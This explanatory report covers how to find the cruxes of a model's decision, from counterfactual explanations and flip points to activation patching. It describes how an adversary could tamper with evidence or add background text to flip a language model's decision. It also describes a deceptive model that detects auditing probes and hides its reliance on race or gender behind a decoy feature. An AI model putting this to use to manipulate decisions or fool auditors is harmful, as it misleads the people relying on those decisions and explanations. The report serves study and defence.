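# Finding the cruxes of a model's decision, and how adversaries could use them to flip it

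## What a decision crux is

A decision crux is a fact, feature or sub-question that a model's decision depends on. If the crux changes, the decision changes or might change. The decision is the option the model selects from a set, such as approve or reject, or supplier A or supplier B. A flip is a change in the selected option after someone changes the model's input, internal state or reasoning.

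Software increasingly relies on language models for such decisions. A model may route a support ticket, pick the tool that an agent uses next, or decide whether a claim goes to a human. In the simplest case, the model scores each option and picks the highest, and some recent systems output nothing else. *Same Facts, Different Decision* (Wang, Chi and Jiang, 2026) calls these typed decision models. They take a free-text description of a case and a question in a fixed form, and return a probability of yes, one of several named options with a probability for each, or a score on a rubric. Jev, from the company TypeSafe, is one example. Other language models write out their reasoning before they answer. Because they sample their words partly at random, two runs on the same request can reason differently and reach different answers. One complete run, including the reasoning, is called a rollout.

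A feature is a property of a model's input that the model could respond to, such as a delivery date or the order in which two suppliers appear on the page.

How far the selected option's score lies above that of its strongest rival is the margin. Xu, Song and colleagues (2026), in *JevOut*, who study how added background text redirects decisions, compute a margin from the probabilities that the model reports. Leaving out a small constant that keeps the value finite, it is

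$$m = \log \frac{p(\text{option})}{\text{highest } p \text{ among the other options}}$$

They compute it for the option that the attacker wants, so it starts below zero and rises above zero at the flip. Scores can change a lot without a flip. *Sirius-Tiamat* (2026), which studied how small a decision model can get before its decisions change, found that deleting layers changed the reported probabilities a lot but left most decisions the same. Rounding the weights, however, caused close to one flip for each unit of probability moved. The suggested reason is that many cases were near a tie, where a small change is enough to flip the decision, though nobody tested that separately.

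An adversary is anyone who wants a particular decision and can influence what the model works from. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy published by the US standards institute NIST, sorts attackers by their goals, capabilities and knowledge. In a slide presentation, Vassilev lists capabilities ranging from control over the training data, the model or its source code to permission only to send queries. For decision models, an attacker near the weaker end of that range is often the realistic one. The adversary in *JevBreak* (2026) is the subject of the decision, or anyone else who can write into the evidence, and controls one field of the record, such as a complaint they filed or a contract clause they drafted. They cannot change the question, the available answers or the other fields. Each query costs something and returns only the answer and the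 probabilities. Wang and colleagues likewise let their attacker add only labelled outside comments. Their attacker accepts any wrong decision, while the one in *JevBreak* wants a specific answer chosen in advance, which is harder unless there are only two options.

### Where the word comes from

The term "crux" comes from arguments between people. *Double crux* (Sabien, 2017) describes a technique from the workshops of the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), a non-profit that teaches reasoning skills. Two people who disagree about a claim A, such as that middle-school students should wear uniforms, look for a second claim B on which they also disagree and on which both their positions rest. B might be that uniforms make it harder for rich and poor students to judge each other by their clothes. The version on CFAR's site sets a strict test, which B passes only if finding out that it was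 false would be enough on its own to make the believer drop A. Ideally, B is also more concrete than A, so that someone can check it.

Forecasting researchers then took up the word, and with them it acquired a number. Dai, Piao and colleagues (2026), in *CruxBench*, a test of whether language models can find informative questions, define a crux as a sub-question whose answer moves beliefs about a target question. They credit earlier work by Rosenberg and colleagues, who used cruxes to study disagreement among human experts about existential risk from AI. The number is the value of information, the average drop in uncertainty that the answer brings:

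$$\mathrm{VOI} = H(p) - \big[\,q\,H(p_1) + (1-q)\,H(p_0)\,\big]$$

Here p is the current probability of the target event, q is the probability that the sub-question resolves yes, and p₁ and p₀ are the probabilities of the target event after a yes and after a no. H is the entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits that is highest at a probability of one half. The formula does not include a decision, so a crux in this sense can move a belief from 0.60 to 0.90 without changing any action based on that belief.

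*Can LLMs Anticipate Their Cruxes?* (Reber, Reber and colleagues, 2026) cites Sabien and defines a crux as a sub-question on which a model's rollouts disagree and whose answer may have changed the conclusion. The words "may have" make this test weaker than Sabien's, and the disagreement is between runs on the same request rather than between two people. If every rollout assumes that supplier A is cheaper, cost is not a crux by this definition, even if reversing that assumption would flip every rollout's conclusion.

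In a separate literature, Fernández-Loría, Provost and Han (2020), in *Explaining Data-Driven Decisions made by AI Systems*, look for the inputs that would change a system's decision if altered, and call them a counterfactual explanation. Here the cruxes are input features. A crux can also be an internal feature, a pattern of activity inside the network that represents something like "this supplier is risky". None of these authors uses "crux" for that, but a similar test applies, which is to alter the internal feature, leave the input alone, and see whether the decision flips. A list of cruxes may therefore contain input features, internal features or sub-questions, and the same model on the same case can yield three different lists.

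### A crux is not the same as an important feature

Suppose a company uses a small model to choose between supplier A and supplier B. The model scores A against B. It starts from −0.2, a slight lean towards B, and adjusts for three findings about A. Lower lifetime cost adds 1.2 if the answer is yes and subtracts 1.2 if it is no. Delivery by June adds or subtracts 0.9, and a clean audit 0.3. With c, d and a standing for the three findings, each +1 for yes and −1 for no,

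$$s = -0.2 + 1.2c + 0.9d + 0.3a, \qquad P(\text{A}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-s}}$$

The model selects A when s is above zero. With two options, s is also the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities, so the margin is the distance of s from zero.

In this case, A has the lower lifetime cost, cannot deliver by June and has a clean audit. The score is 0.4, and A wins with probability 0.60. The findings can combine in only eight ways, so one table can show the model's output for every combination.

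| Findings reversed | Lower cost | June delivery | Clean audit | Score | P(A) | Selected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | yes | no | yes | 0.4 | 0.60 | A |
| Audit | yes | no | no | −0.2 | 0.45 | B |
| Cost | no | no | yes | −2.0 | 0.12 | B |
| Delivery | yes | yes | yes | 2.2 | 0.90 | A |
| Delivery and audit | yes | yes | no | 1.6 | 0.83 | A |
| Cost and delivery | no | yes | yes | −0.2 | 0.45 | B |
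| Cost and audit | no | no | no | −2.6 | 0.07 | B |
| All | no | yes | no | −0.8 | 0.31 | B |

Reversing either the audit or the cost flips the decision, so both are cruxes. Delivery is not a crux, although it has three times the audit's weight, because it already counts against A and reversing it only increases A's lead. In this model, reversing a finding moves the score by twice the finding's weight, so it flips the decision exactly when the finding favours the winner and twice its weight exceeds the margin. Twice the audit's weight is 0.6, and the margin is 0.4. If the margin had been 0.7, the same audit finding would not have been a crux.

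Measuring how far each finding moves beliefs ranks the two in the opposite order. Dai and colleagues score a single observed update by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. Applied loosely to the supplier model's probability, it gives about 0.33 bits for the delivery finding, which moves the probability from 0.60 to 0.90, and about 0.06 bits for the audit finding, which moves it from 0.60 to 0.45.

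Fernández-Loría and colleagues make the general point with a tiny system of their own. It has three features, all equal to 1, and makes a positive decision when

$$x_1 + x_2 + 10x_1x_3 + 10x_2x_3 \ge 1$$

The score is 22. A common way to divide credit for it among the features is the Shapley value, the average change a feature makes to the score when features are added one at a time, taken over every possible order. The values are 6, 6 and 10, with x₃ the largest. But setting x₃ to zero leaves a score of 2, still above the threshold, and x₃ doesn't affect the decision under any setting of the other two features. Ranking cruxes by importance score would therefore put the only irrelevant feature first.

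Whether a feature is a crux also depends on how it is changed. Their method replaces a feature with a default, such as the population average, to simulate not having that evidence. If the supplier model added nothing for a missing audit, the score would fall from 0.4 to 0.1 and A would still win. The audit is therefore a crux if it is reversed but not if it is deleted. Neither answer is wrong, but a list of cruxes is hard to use if it doesn't name the change behind them.

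Some cruxes also settle a decision only if they turn out one way. *A taxonomy of Cruxes*, a follow-up post on the double-crux technique, gives the example of whether a project would bankrupt the company. Learning that it would is enough to settle the decision, but learning that it would not leaves the decision open. Lifetime cost is a crux of this kind in the supplier model. If A is not cheaper, B wins whatever the other findings are, but if A is cheaper, A wins in only three of the four combinations of the other findings.

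### Joint cruxes

If the case changes so that A can deliver by June, all three findings favour A and the score is 2.2. Reversing delivery alone leaves 0.4 and reversing the audit alone leaves 1.6, so A still wins in both cases. Reversing both gives −0.2, so B wins. Delivery and the audit are a joint crux because reversing them together flips the decision and reversing either alone does not. Cost remains a crux by itself. The audit was a crux on its own in the original case, but it no longer is, because the favourable delivery finding widened A's margin. A finding is therefore a crux only relative to a particular case, with the other findings held fixed.

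Fernández-Loría and colleagues give an exact definition that covers single and joint cruxes alike. Let C be the system, I the case, c the decision, and I′(E) the same case with every feature in the set E moved to its replacement value. Then E explains the decision if

$$C(I'(E)) \neq c \quad\text{and}\quad C(I'(E')) = c \text{ for every smaller set } E' \subset E$$

The first condition, called causal, requires that the set as a whole flips the decision. The second, irreducible, excludes sets with members that aren't needed for the flip. For example, cost and audit together flip the original supplier decision, but each does so alone, so the pair is not a joint crux.

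Importance scores do not distinguish the two situations. In the three-feature system above, removing either x₁ or x₂ alone leaves a score of 11, and removing both leaves 0, so the only explanation is the pair. If the scoring rule is instead the product x₁x₂, removing either feature alone flips the decision. The Shapley values, computed here for the decision rather than the score, are 0.5, 0.5 and 0 under both rules.

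People's beliefs can also depend on several cruxes jointly. *A taxonomy of Cruxes* describes someone who will leave a job to start a business only if the work would be more fulfilling and the family would not suffer financially. The CFAR text describes a person who could have eight "co-cruxes", any five of which would be enough. Joint cruxes are hard to find when testing a model, because changing one finding at a time never reveals them and twenty findings form more than a million possible sets.

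### Legitimate and spurious cruxes

A flip shows that the decision depends on something, but not whether it should. A crux is legitimate if the decision should change when it changes. The audit is a legitimate crux if the company's purchasing rules say that a failed audit counts against a supplier, though the model may still give it too much or too little weight. A spurious crux is something that shouldn't affect the decision, such as wording or an irrelevant background detail. For example, suppose that adding a sentence about supplier A's founding year to the file lowers the score by 0.5, to −0.1. The contract then goes to B because of an irrelevant date.

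Xu and colleagues found real cases of this kind by adding sentences that don't change the correct answer. In one case, adding a remark about future generations to a climate-ethics question moved Jev from the right answer, with 0.97 confidence, to a wrong one, with 0.54 confidence.

The model cannot supply the line between the two kinds of crux. Wang and colleagues draw it by separating the rule, which the question fixes, from the facts of the case, which the record and authorized sources supply. The correct decision is the rule applied to the facts. They call a change of decision legitimate if and only if it can be traced to a change of facts by an authorized source, and call every other change manipulation. Their definition classifies the change, whereas "legitimate crux" classifies the thing changed, so a decision can flip on a legitimate crux and still be manipulated. This happens if supplier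 B's agent slips a forged audit report into the file. Awkwardly, the definition depends on the source of a statement and not on whether it is true, so an outsider who flips the decision by correctly pointing out that A's audit certificate has expired has manipulated it. The sensible response is presumably to have someone authorized verify the tip and enter it in the record. Neither distinction settles whether the new decision is worse than the old one, since the grading standard may accept both suppliers.

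### Dual use

A reviewer can use a list of cruxes to decide what to check, and an adversary can use it to decide what to change. In the original supplier case the list reads "cost, audit". A reviewer with one free hour should spend it on the cost estimate and the audit certificate before the delivery date. Supplier B's agent can see from the same list that arguing about delivery is pointless, and will target whichever crux is easier to tamper with, which may well be the assumptions behind a cost estimate rather than a signed certificate. The CFAR version of Sabien's essay describes the same problem between people. In an ordinary hostile argument, each side guesses what the other's position rests on so that it can attack it, and each has a reason to hide what its own position rests on. *SoK* (2026), a survey of privacy attacks that exploit explanations of model outputs, describes a technical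 counterpart in model extraction, the copying of a model by querying it. There, a counterfactual explanation can show the attacker where a decision boundary lies, and importance scores can suggest which features to disturb. Keeping the list secret gives only partial protection, because an outsider who can query the model and read its probabilities can see which attempts shrink the margin and work out some of the cruxes by trial.

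## Finding cruxes by changing the input

The most direct way to find a crux is to edit the input, run the model again and see whether the decision changes. A careful analyst first lists the features that may change and the values they may take, then searches for the smallest change that flips the decision, reruns the model to confirm the flip, and compares the result with that of a control change that should make no difference.

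In the supplier case, the list holds the three yes-or-no findings about A. The search tries single reversals before pairs and finds that reversing either the audit or the cost flips the decision. To confirm that the audit is a crux, the analyst changes that line in the actual file and runs the actual model on it. This check matters most if the search used a shortcut, such as a simplified copy of the model. As a control, the analyst rewords the audit line but leaves A with a clean audit. If the rewording also flips the decision, the model may be responding to the wording and not to the audit.

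The search can only find cruxes among the items on the list. If the list covers cost, delivery and audit, the search will miss a sentence about A's founding year that flips the decision. "Smallest" also needs a definition, which could be the fewest findings changed, the fewest words edited or, for numbers, the shortest distance.

### Flip points

When the features are numbers, the smallest change has a geometric meaning. The inputs for which the model selects A and the inputs for which it selects B fill separate regions, and on the boundary between them both options score equally. Yousefzadeh and O'Leary (2019), in *Interpreting Neural Networks Using Flip Points*, call any point on this boundary a flip point. If a network has two outputs z₁ and z₂ that sum to one, the flip point nearest to an input x solves

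$$\min_{\hat{x}} \lVert \hat{x} - x \rVert \quad\text{subject to}\quad z_1(\hat{x}) = \tfrac{1}{2}$$

where the double bars stand for a measure of distance that suits the data. With more than two options, the constraint for a flip from option i to option j is that their scores are equal and every other score is lower. Each rival then has its own nearest flip point.

Suppose the three supplier findings were grades that could take any value from −1 to 1. The original case has cost 1, delivery −1 and audit 1, and the nearest flip point has cost 0.69, delivery −1 and audit 0.92. Without the limits, the nearest flip point would have a delivery grade of −1.15, below the worst possible grade, so the problem has to include limits of this kind as constraints.

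The nearest flip point differs from the original input mostly in the cost grade, because changing the cost grade shifts the score four times as much as changing the audit grade by the same amount. This is the right answer only if both changes are equally hard to make. If supplier B's agent could alter an audit grade far more easily than a cost estimate, the distance measure should count audit changes as shorter, and the nearest flip point would then differ mostly in the audit grade.

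*Auditing and Debugging Deep Learning Models via Decision Boundaries* (Yousefzadeh and O'Leary, 2020) adds constrained flip points, for which only chosen features may vary. In the graded supplier case, changing cost alone reaches the boundary at 0.67, changing the audit alone reaches it at −0.33, and changing delivery alone never reaches it. The paper's sample report shows that the method can also find a joint crux. In it, a model recommends against bail for an unemployed 40-year-old man with two prior arrests. Having one prior arrest instead of two would not change the recommendation, and changing his age alone would do so only if he were 54 or older. But if he were 45 and had one prior arrest, the model would recommend bail.

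These searches are fast. Yousefzadeh and O'Leary (2019) ran them on 12-layer networks with a 2017 MacBook, and each input took less than a second for two sets of images and a set of breast-cancer records. Inputs from the Adult Income dataset of census records took about five seconds each because they mix discrete and continuous features. A network's boundary curves, so a solver can stop at a flip point that is closer to the input than those around it but isn't the nearest overall. The flip point is still real, but a smaller change might also work. Yousefzadeh and O'Leary (2020) ran several solvers, which almost always reached the same point, and concluded that the solvers had usually found the nearest one.

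An input can also lie close to the decision boundary even when the model assigns its class a high probability. In Yousefzadeh and O'Leary (2019), wrong classifications tended to lie very close to a flip point, though many had very high output probabilities. A wide margin between output probabilities therefore doesn't guarantee that changing the decision requires a large edit.

*The Pros and Cons of Adversarial Robustness* (Izza and Marques-Silva, 2023) proves that every classifier with real-valued inputs has flip points if it ever gives two different answers. The answer has to change somewhere on a straight line between two inputs with different answers, and an arbitrarily small change flips the answer for inputs next to that point. The paper's example is a one-feature classifier whose answer changes at about 0.6946. Someone who tests it only at 0.7, a point from its training data, would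 find it stable against changes smaller than about 0.0054 and could wrongly conclude that it is stable everywhere.

### Sets that fix a decision and sets that can flip it

For features such as yes/no findings, researchers in formal explainability, who want explanations with proofs attached, use two definitions. Let κ be the model, v the case, c its decision and F the full list of features. A sufficient explanation (the literature also says "abductive") is a minimal set X of features that fixes the decision. As long as the features in X keep their values, nothing that happens to the others can change it:

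$$\forall x:\; \Big[\bigwedge_{i \in X} x_i = v_i\Big] \rightarrow \kappa(x) = c$$

A contrastive explanation is a minimal set Y whose change can alter the decision while everything outside Y stays put:

$$\exists x:\; \Big[\bigwedge_{i \in F \setminus Y} x_i = v_i\Big] \wedge \kappa(x) \neq c$$

"Minimal" means that no feature can be left out. Contrastive explanations are what this report calls single and joint cruxes. Under the definition from Fernández-Loría and colleagues, each feature changes to one replacement value, whereas under the contrastive definition it can change to any value. The two definitions agree when the features are yes/no findings, because the only possible change is to reverse them.

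The table of the supplier model's eight outputs contains everything needed to find both kinds.

| Case | Minimal sets that can flip the decision | Minimal sets that fix it |
|---|---|---|
| A cannot deliver by June | {cost}, {audit} | {cost, audit} |
| A can deliver by June | {cost}, {delivery, audit} | {cost, delivery}, {cost, audit} |

In the top row, lower cost and a passed audit together guarantee that A wins, whether or not it can deliver in June. Lower cost alone does not, because a failed audit without June delivery gives −0.2. In the bottom row, lower cost plus either of the other two findings is enough for A to win.

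The two columns determine each other. A hitting set of a collection of sets shares at least one member with each of them. In both rows, the sets on the right are the minimal hitting sets of those on the left, and vice versa. Ignatiev, Narodytska and colleagues (2020), in *On Relating 'Why?' and 'Why Not?' Explanations*, proved that this always holds, building on work from the 1980s on diagnosing faulty systems. If a group of fixed features contains no member of some contrastive set, every feature in that set is free to change, and the decision can flip. If the group contains at least one member of every contrastive set, no complete contrastive set is free, so the decision can't flip. Removing the surplus members from such a group leaves a minimal hitting set.

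To flip the decision, supplier B's agent needs to change only one set from the left column. A reviewer who wants to protect the choice of A needs to secure one set from the right column. In the bottom row, the reviewer can secure either delivery or audit, whichever is easier to verify. The guarantee covers only changes to the listed findings.

### Computing the sets with an adversarial search

An adversarial example is an input close to the original on which the model decides differently. The features that differ between the two inputs always include a contrastive explanation, so a tool that finds adversarial examples can also find cruxes. *From Robustness to Explainability and Back Again* (Huang and Marques-Silva, 2023) describes a procedure that uses such a tool to find a sufficient explanation. The procedure starts with every feature fixed and frees them one at a time. After freeing each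 feature, it searches for a setting of the free features that flips the decision, and if one exists, it fixes that feature again. The features still fixed at the end are a minimal sufficient set.

Finding a contrastive explanation works the other way round. In the supplier case where A can deliver by June, the search starts with all three findings free. With cost fixed, a flip is still possible because delivery and audit can both turn negative, so cost stays fixed. Fixing delivery as well leaves only the audit free, and reversing the audit alone gives 1.6, which doesn't flip the decision, so delivery is freed again. Fixing the audit instead also rules out a flip, so the audit is freed too. The three searches leave delivery and audit free, and these are the joint crux. The result depends on the order, and fixing delivery before cost would have ended with cost alone.

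Izza and Marques-Silva describe a loop for finding the whole list. It records each set it finds, excludes every candidate that the set already covers, and repeats until none are left. The list can be very long. A decision that flipped whenever any ten of twenty findings changed would have 184,756 contrastive explanations.

The method is slow because each search has to cover every combination of values for the free features. To leave a feature free, the tool has to prove that none of those combinations flips the decision. According to Huang and Marques-Silva, exact explanations had previously been possible only for networks with about 20 ReLU units, the simple switching elements that make up many networks. By considering only changes within a set distance of the case, they reached 300 units in networks with five inputs, allowing up to 4,800 seconds per search. When a search ran out of time,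 they kept the feature fixed. The resulting set still guarantees the decision within that distance, but may contain features it doesn't need.

The distance limit affects which features must be fixed, as well as the run time. In one of the paper's small examples, all three features must be fixed if unfixed features can take any value, but fixing the first is enough if the total change is at most 1. A sufficient set found with such a limit protects only against small changes, so it doesn't protect against someone who can replace a whole document.

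Larger inputs need more searches. *Space Explanations of Neural Network Classification* (2025) timed VeriX, a tool that runs one proof per feature, on images of up to 50 by 50 pixels, the largest of which need 2,500 proofs for a single decision. Models with a simple structure can need far fewer proofs. *Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models* (2026) covers models that add up a separate function of each feature, as the supplier model does, and reduces the number of proofs to roughly the logarithm of the number of features. *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (2025) reached networks with hundreds of thousands of neurons, but only networks whose training had made them easier to prove things about. None of these models is close to the size of a current language model, and *Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models* acknowledges that such proofs don't yet scale to state-of-the-art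 models.

### Editing text for a language model

Text also has no ready-made list of features, and even a short file can be edited in unlimited ways. The usual workaround is to have one language model propose edits and then run the target model on the edited files. The proposals don't have to be reliable, because each one is checked against the target's decisions, and a bad one wastes only a few queries. The target can also propose edits to its own input, though how well models predict their own cruxes is a separate question. An attacker can run the same kind of search over added background text.

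Random sampling makes the check harder. Suppose a language model picks supplier A in 60% of its runs. Two runs on the identical file then disagree 48% of the time, so comparing one run before an edit with one run after it would produce "flips" constantly, even if the edit did nothing. The analyst instead runs each version many times and computes a flip rate r, the share of runs whose answer differs from the majority answer on the original file. Rerunning the unedited file gives a retest baseline, and the effect of an edit v is the difference:

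$$\Delta(v) = r(v) - r(\text{retest})$$

If the language model had the same probabilities as the supplier model, the retest rate would be about 0.40. Reversing the audit would raise the rate to about 0.55, an effect of 0.15. Reversing delivery would lower it to 0.10, an effect of −0.30, because that change makes A more secure. Ten runs of each version are too few to detect the audit's effect, since the standard error of the difference would be about 0.22. The effect would reach twice its standard error at about ninety runs of each.

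*Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* (Chandak, Alkin and colleagues, 2026) applied this design to 50 clinical dilemmas. Each one describes a patient and offers two medically reasonable recommendations that favour different ethical values, such as respecting the patient's wishes or avoiding harm. GPT-5.2 split every description into neutral background and phrases that bear on the values. It then paraphrased those phrases at five levels, changing from 20% to 100% of the words, and left the rest of the text unchanged. It also wrote reversed versions, in which, for example, a patient who had preferred one treatment now prefers the other. Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro decided each version ten times.

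Rerunning the original text gave a flip rate of 3%. With paraphrases, the mean flip rate stayed below 9% at every level of rewording, and the difference from rerunning was not statistically significant (p = 0.58). Reversing the ethical content raised the flip rate to 23%. The flip rate rose slightly with the amount of rewording, but that trend explained less than 0.3% of the variation.

A rate near 9% against a baseline of 3% looks like a real gap, and the test result doesn't rule one out. The test compares ranks, not means, so a few sensitive cases could raise the average without changing the test result much. The baseline may also be too low. From Chandak and colleagues' description, the same retest runs seem to be used to set the majority answer and then scored against it. For a model that picks A 60% of the time, ten runs scored against their own majority give a flip rate of about 32%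 on average, while ten fresh runs on the same file would give about 44%. Using one batch of reruns to set the majority and another to measure the baseline avoids the problem.

The 23% is also an average, so a few phrases could flip the decision every time, or many phrases could flip it occasionally. Only the first pattern would yield a short list of cruxes. The decision stayed the same in most runs even after a reversal, so many of these phrases were probably not cruxes on their own, though some could belong to joint cruxes. The paraphrase test also used a fixed answer format, whereas the models answered in free text in the main experiment because the researchers worried that a fixed format might cut the reasoning short and alter the decision.

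Running each version only ten times was less of a problem here than in the supplier example, because these models rarely changed their answers. Eleven of the twelve models in the main experiment gave the same answer in all ten runs on at least half of the cases. The 25 physicians who judged the same cases still disagreed about many of them. In 24 of the 50, no more than 70% of the physicians chose the same option. A low retest rate therefore shows that a model is consistent, but not whether the other option would also have been acceptable.

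A list of cruxes also goes out of date when the model changes. When the researchers reran the dilemmas on GPT-5.6 Sol in July 2026, its majority recommendation differed from GPT-5.2's in six of the 50 cases.

### How input explanations go wrong

Many explanation tools skip the search for a flip and measure the gradient, which is how fast the score changes when a feature changes slightly. In the supplier model the gradient is just the list of weights, so delivery ranks above the audit in every case, including the original one, where the audit is a crux and delivery is not. Joint cruxes can disappear altogether. Suppose a model accepts a supplier that holds either of two safety certificates, and scores their validity u and v, each from 0 to 1, as

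$$s = 1 - 2(1-u)(1-v)$$

When both certificates are valid, s is 1 and its gradient with respect to each is zero, so ranking inputs by gradient would mark both as irrelevant. Removing either one leaves s at 1, but removing both lowers it to −1 and flips the decision.

Edits can also produce inputs that would never occur. Yousefzadeh and O'Leary (2020) give the example of changing a person's income while holding net worth constant, when the two normally move together. Similarly, in a text, if an analyst changes "cannot deliver by June" to "can deliver by June" but leaves in a factory schedule that runs to August, the model may respond to the contradiction instead of the delivery date. Analysts can avoid this by changing linked details together or by taking the replacement from another real file. Izza and Marques-Silva point out that automated proofs also normally treat every combination of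 values as possible, unless someone supplies rules that exclude the impossible ones.

Explaining a decision can take so many model calls that analysts look for shortcuts. LIME and SHAP, two popular tools that score features by varying them, by default call the model 5,000 and 500 times respectively to explain one decision, according to *Rule of Thumb* (Rawal, Onitiu and colleagues, 2026). One alternative is to train a copy of the model and explain the copy. Journalists at The Markup had built such a copy to audit Amazon's product rankings. Rawal and colleagues repeated the audit and trained several other copies that were about equally accurate. Amazon's own brand was the most important feature in every copy, but the next most important feature varied. A crux found on a copy is therefore tentative until tests on the real model confirm it.

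Someone may also mislead the explainer deliberately, either by changing the input or by building a deceptive model. Yousefzadeh and O'Leary (2019) cite work by Ghorbani and colleagues, who made changes to inputs that were too small for a person to notice and left a model's answer the same, but greatly altered the explanation. A deceptive model can exploit the artificial inputs that LIME and SHAP use, because it can be built to detect them. It bases its decisions on a sensitive feature such as race for realistic inputs, but switches to a harmless decoy for artificial ones, so the explanation shows the decoy instead of the sensitive feature.

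Rawal and colleagues recreated this attack, devised by other researchers, using data on criminal justice and lending. The models based their decisions on race or gender but were built to hide this. In all but one of ten experiments, LIME or SHAP ranked the sensitive feature first at most 5% of the time. In the remaining experiment, they still ranked the decoy first more often than the sensitive feature. Rawal and colleagues' method, Rule of Thumb, ranked the sensitive feature first more than 89% of the time in every experiment, and every time in six of them.

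Rule of Thumb resists the attack because it never sends the model an artificial input. It takes a record of real cases and decisions and learns to predict the decision C(x) from any subset J of the features:

$$C(x) \approx F\Big(\sum_{j \in J} f_j(x_j) + G\Big)$$

Here f_j(x_j) is what knowing feature j contributes to the prediction, G is the starting guess with no features known, and F converts the total into a probability. During training, the method hides features at random so that it can predict from whichever features remain. The hidden switch in the dishonest models never activates because every case in the record is realistic.

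The test was narrow. The attack targets tools that vary the input, the hidden rules depended on a single feature, and nobody tried to build a model that would fool Rule of Thumb itself. The method also gives a high score to a feature that helps to predict the decision, even if the model never uses it, so a high score doesn't show that the feature is a crux. If most suppliers that fail audits come from one region, region could score highly even though changing it wouldn't flip any decisions. Checking whether a feature is a crux still requires editing it and rerunning the model. The edited file has to look like a real one, so that a hidden switch can't distinguish it from an ordinary case and the model applies its normal rule.

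## Finding the internal features a decision depends on

Editing an input can show that a sentence flips a decision, but not which concept inside the model caused the flip. In the supplier example, a sentence about A's founding year switched the contract to B. The model may have inferred from the date that A is inexperienced, or that it is short of money. Knowing which concept mattered helps predict what else would flip the decision. If it was inexperience, a remark about A's newly appointed manager could have the same effect, and if it was money, a remark about a bank loan could. An analyst with access to the model's internals can look for the concept directly.

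### Activation patching

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. Each layer has attention heads, which copy information from one token to another, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which transforms the information at each token separately. The numbers that these components produce during a run are the model's activations. Activation patching copies an activation from a run on one input into a run on another. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, set out the steps, which would look like this for the supplier file:

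1. Write two files that differ only in A's founding year. Suppose that with 1983 the margin is 0.4 and A wins, and with 2023 the score is −0.1 and B wins.
2. Run the model on the 2023 file and save its activations.
3. Run it on the 1983 file, but replace one activation with the saved one and let the later layers compute as usual.
4. Record A's score.
5. Repeat for each activation of interest.

If the patched score is −0.1, the activation carries the whole effect of the date. If it is 0.2, the activation carries two fifths of the effect and the decision doesn't flip.

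A patch only reveals components that respond to the difference between the two inputs. Heimersheim and Nanda use a model that completes "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". Patching from a run on "The Louvre is in" finds the components that handle the landmark, while an Italian version of the sentence finds those that handle the language. Similarly, patching between the two founding years would miss components that weigh cost. The location of a patch also matters. Replacing the last layer's output at the final token always reproduces the other decision, because that activation already contains the result of everything before it. This patch therefore doesn't show which concept was responsible.

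Patching in the two directions can give different results. Copying activations from the 2023 run into the 1983 run shows which ones the choice of A needs, and copying from 1983 into 2023 shows which are enough to restore A. Suppose two components both encode that A is well established, and either one is enough for the model to choose A. Replacing just one of them in the 1983 run changes nothing because the other still works, but inserting either one into the 2023 run restores A. If the model chooses A only when both components encode this, replacing either one in the 1983 run changes the choice, but inserting just one into the 2023 run does not. Running both directions therefore helps to find joint cruxes inside the model without testing every pair of components.

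When searching for the features a decision depends on, measuring the margin works better than counting flips. A count of flips misses a component that cuts the margin from 0.4 to 0.05 but includes one that moves it from 0.05 to −0.05. Changes in probability can also mislead. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that adding 2 to an option's score can raise its probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on where it started. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) describes an experiment on factual recall in GPT-2 XL that used a ratio to show how strongly the effect concentrated on the last token of the subject's name. The ratio was 4.33 when measured by probability and 1.22 when measured by the difference in scores. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) reports both the fall in the score difference and the share of predictions flipped, and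 treats the first as the better measure of a patch's success. But a crux is defined by the flip, so an analyst should use the margin to find candidates and then check whether any of them changes the decision.

A patch can also shrink the margin just by damaging the model, which makes it less certain about everything. Looking at each option's score separately helps distinguish this from a real effect on the decision.

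### Estimating the effect from the gradient

An exact patch needs a separate run for every activation, and a model can have tens of thousands of candidates in each layer. Attribution patching estimates all the effects from two ordinary runs and one backward pass, the calculation that gives the gradient. If h is an activation in the first run, h′ its value in the second and m the score of A against B,

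$$\text{estimated effect} = (h' - h)\,\frac{\partial m}{\partial h}$$

with the gradient taken in the first run. Suppose that h measures how strongly the model represents A as inexperienced, and that it is 0 with the 1983 date and 2 with the 2023 date. If the gradient is −0.25, the estimate is 2 × −0.25 = −0.5. When the score responds in a straight line, this is exactly right, and the decision flips at −0.1.

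Now suppose that the model responds to h like a switch, so that

$$m(h) = 0.4 - \frac{0.5}{1+e^{-6(h-1)}}$$

The score still falls from 0.40 to −0.10 as h goes from 0 to 2. But the curve is almost flat at h = 0, where the gradient is about −0.007, so the estimate is only −0.015, and the method would rank a crux among the irrelevant activations. *AtP* (2024) describes this failure in attention heads, whose attention weights barely respond to small changes once they are close to zero or one. Its fix is to recompute the attention weights exactly and use the gradient only for the rest of the network. Another fix is to average the gradient at several points between the two activations. With ten points, the estimate for the switch is −0.50.

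In *When Attribution Patching Lies*, Zhang and Wang (2026) compared attribution patching's estimates with exact patches for 14 combinations of model and task. For the five components with the largest true effects, the average error was between 7% and 69% of the range of true effects. In a task where GPT-2 has to choose which of two names completes a sentence, an attention head that detects repeated words had the seventh-largest true effect, but its estimated effect was 4.4 times too small and ranked 27th. Zhang and Wang trace most of the error to the layers after the patched component, which is why earlier corrections that accounted only for the component itself worked poorly.

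They also offer a warning score. For a single activation it is

$$R = \frac{\left|\tfrac{1}{2}\,m''(h)\,(h'-h)^2\right|}{\left|\text{estimated effect}\right|}$$

where m″ is the curvature, or how fast the gradient itself changes. They flag an estimate when R is above 0.3. The misjudged head scored 1.32, and the switch above would score about 6. On one model, Pythia-410M, the rule caught 89% of the estimates that were off by more than half, but only 36% of the flagged estimates were that bad. Adding the curvature term back to the estimate is also a partial correction. It moved the head from 27th to 12th, and it would change the estimate for the switch from −0.015 to about −0.10, still far from −0.50. For a suspected crux, an exact patch is safer.

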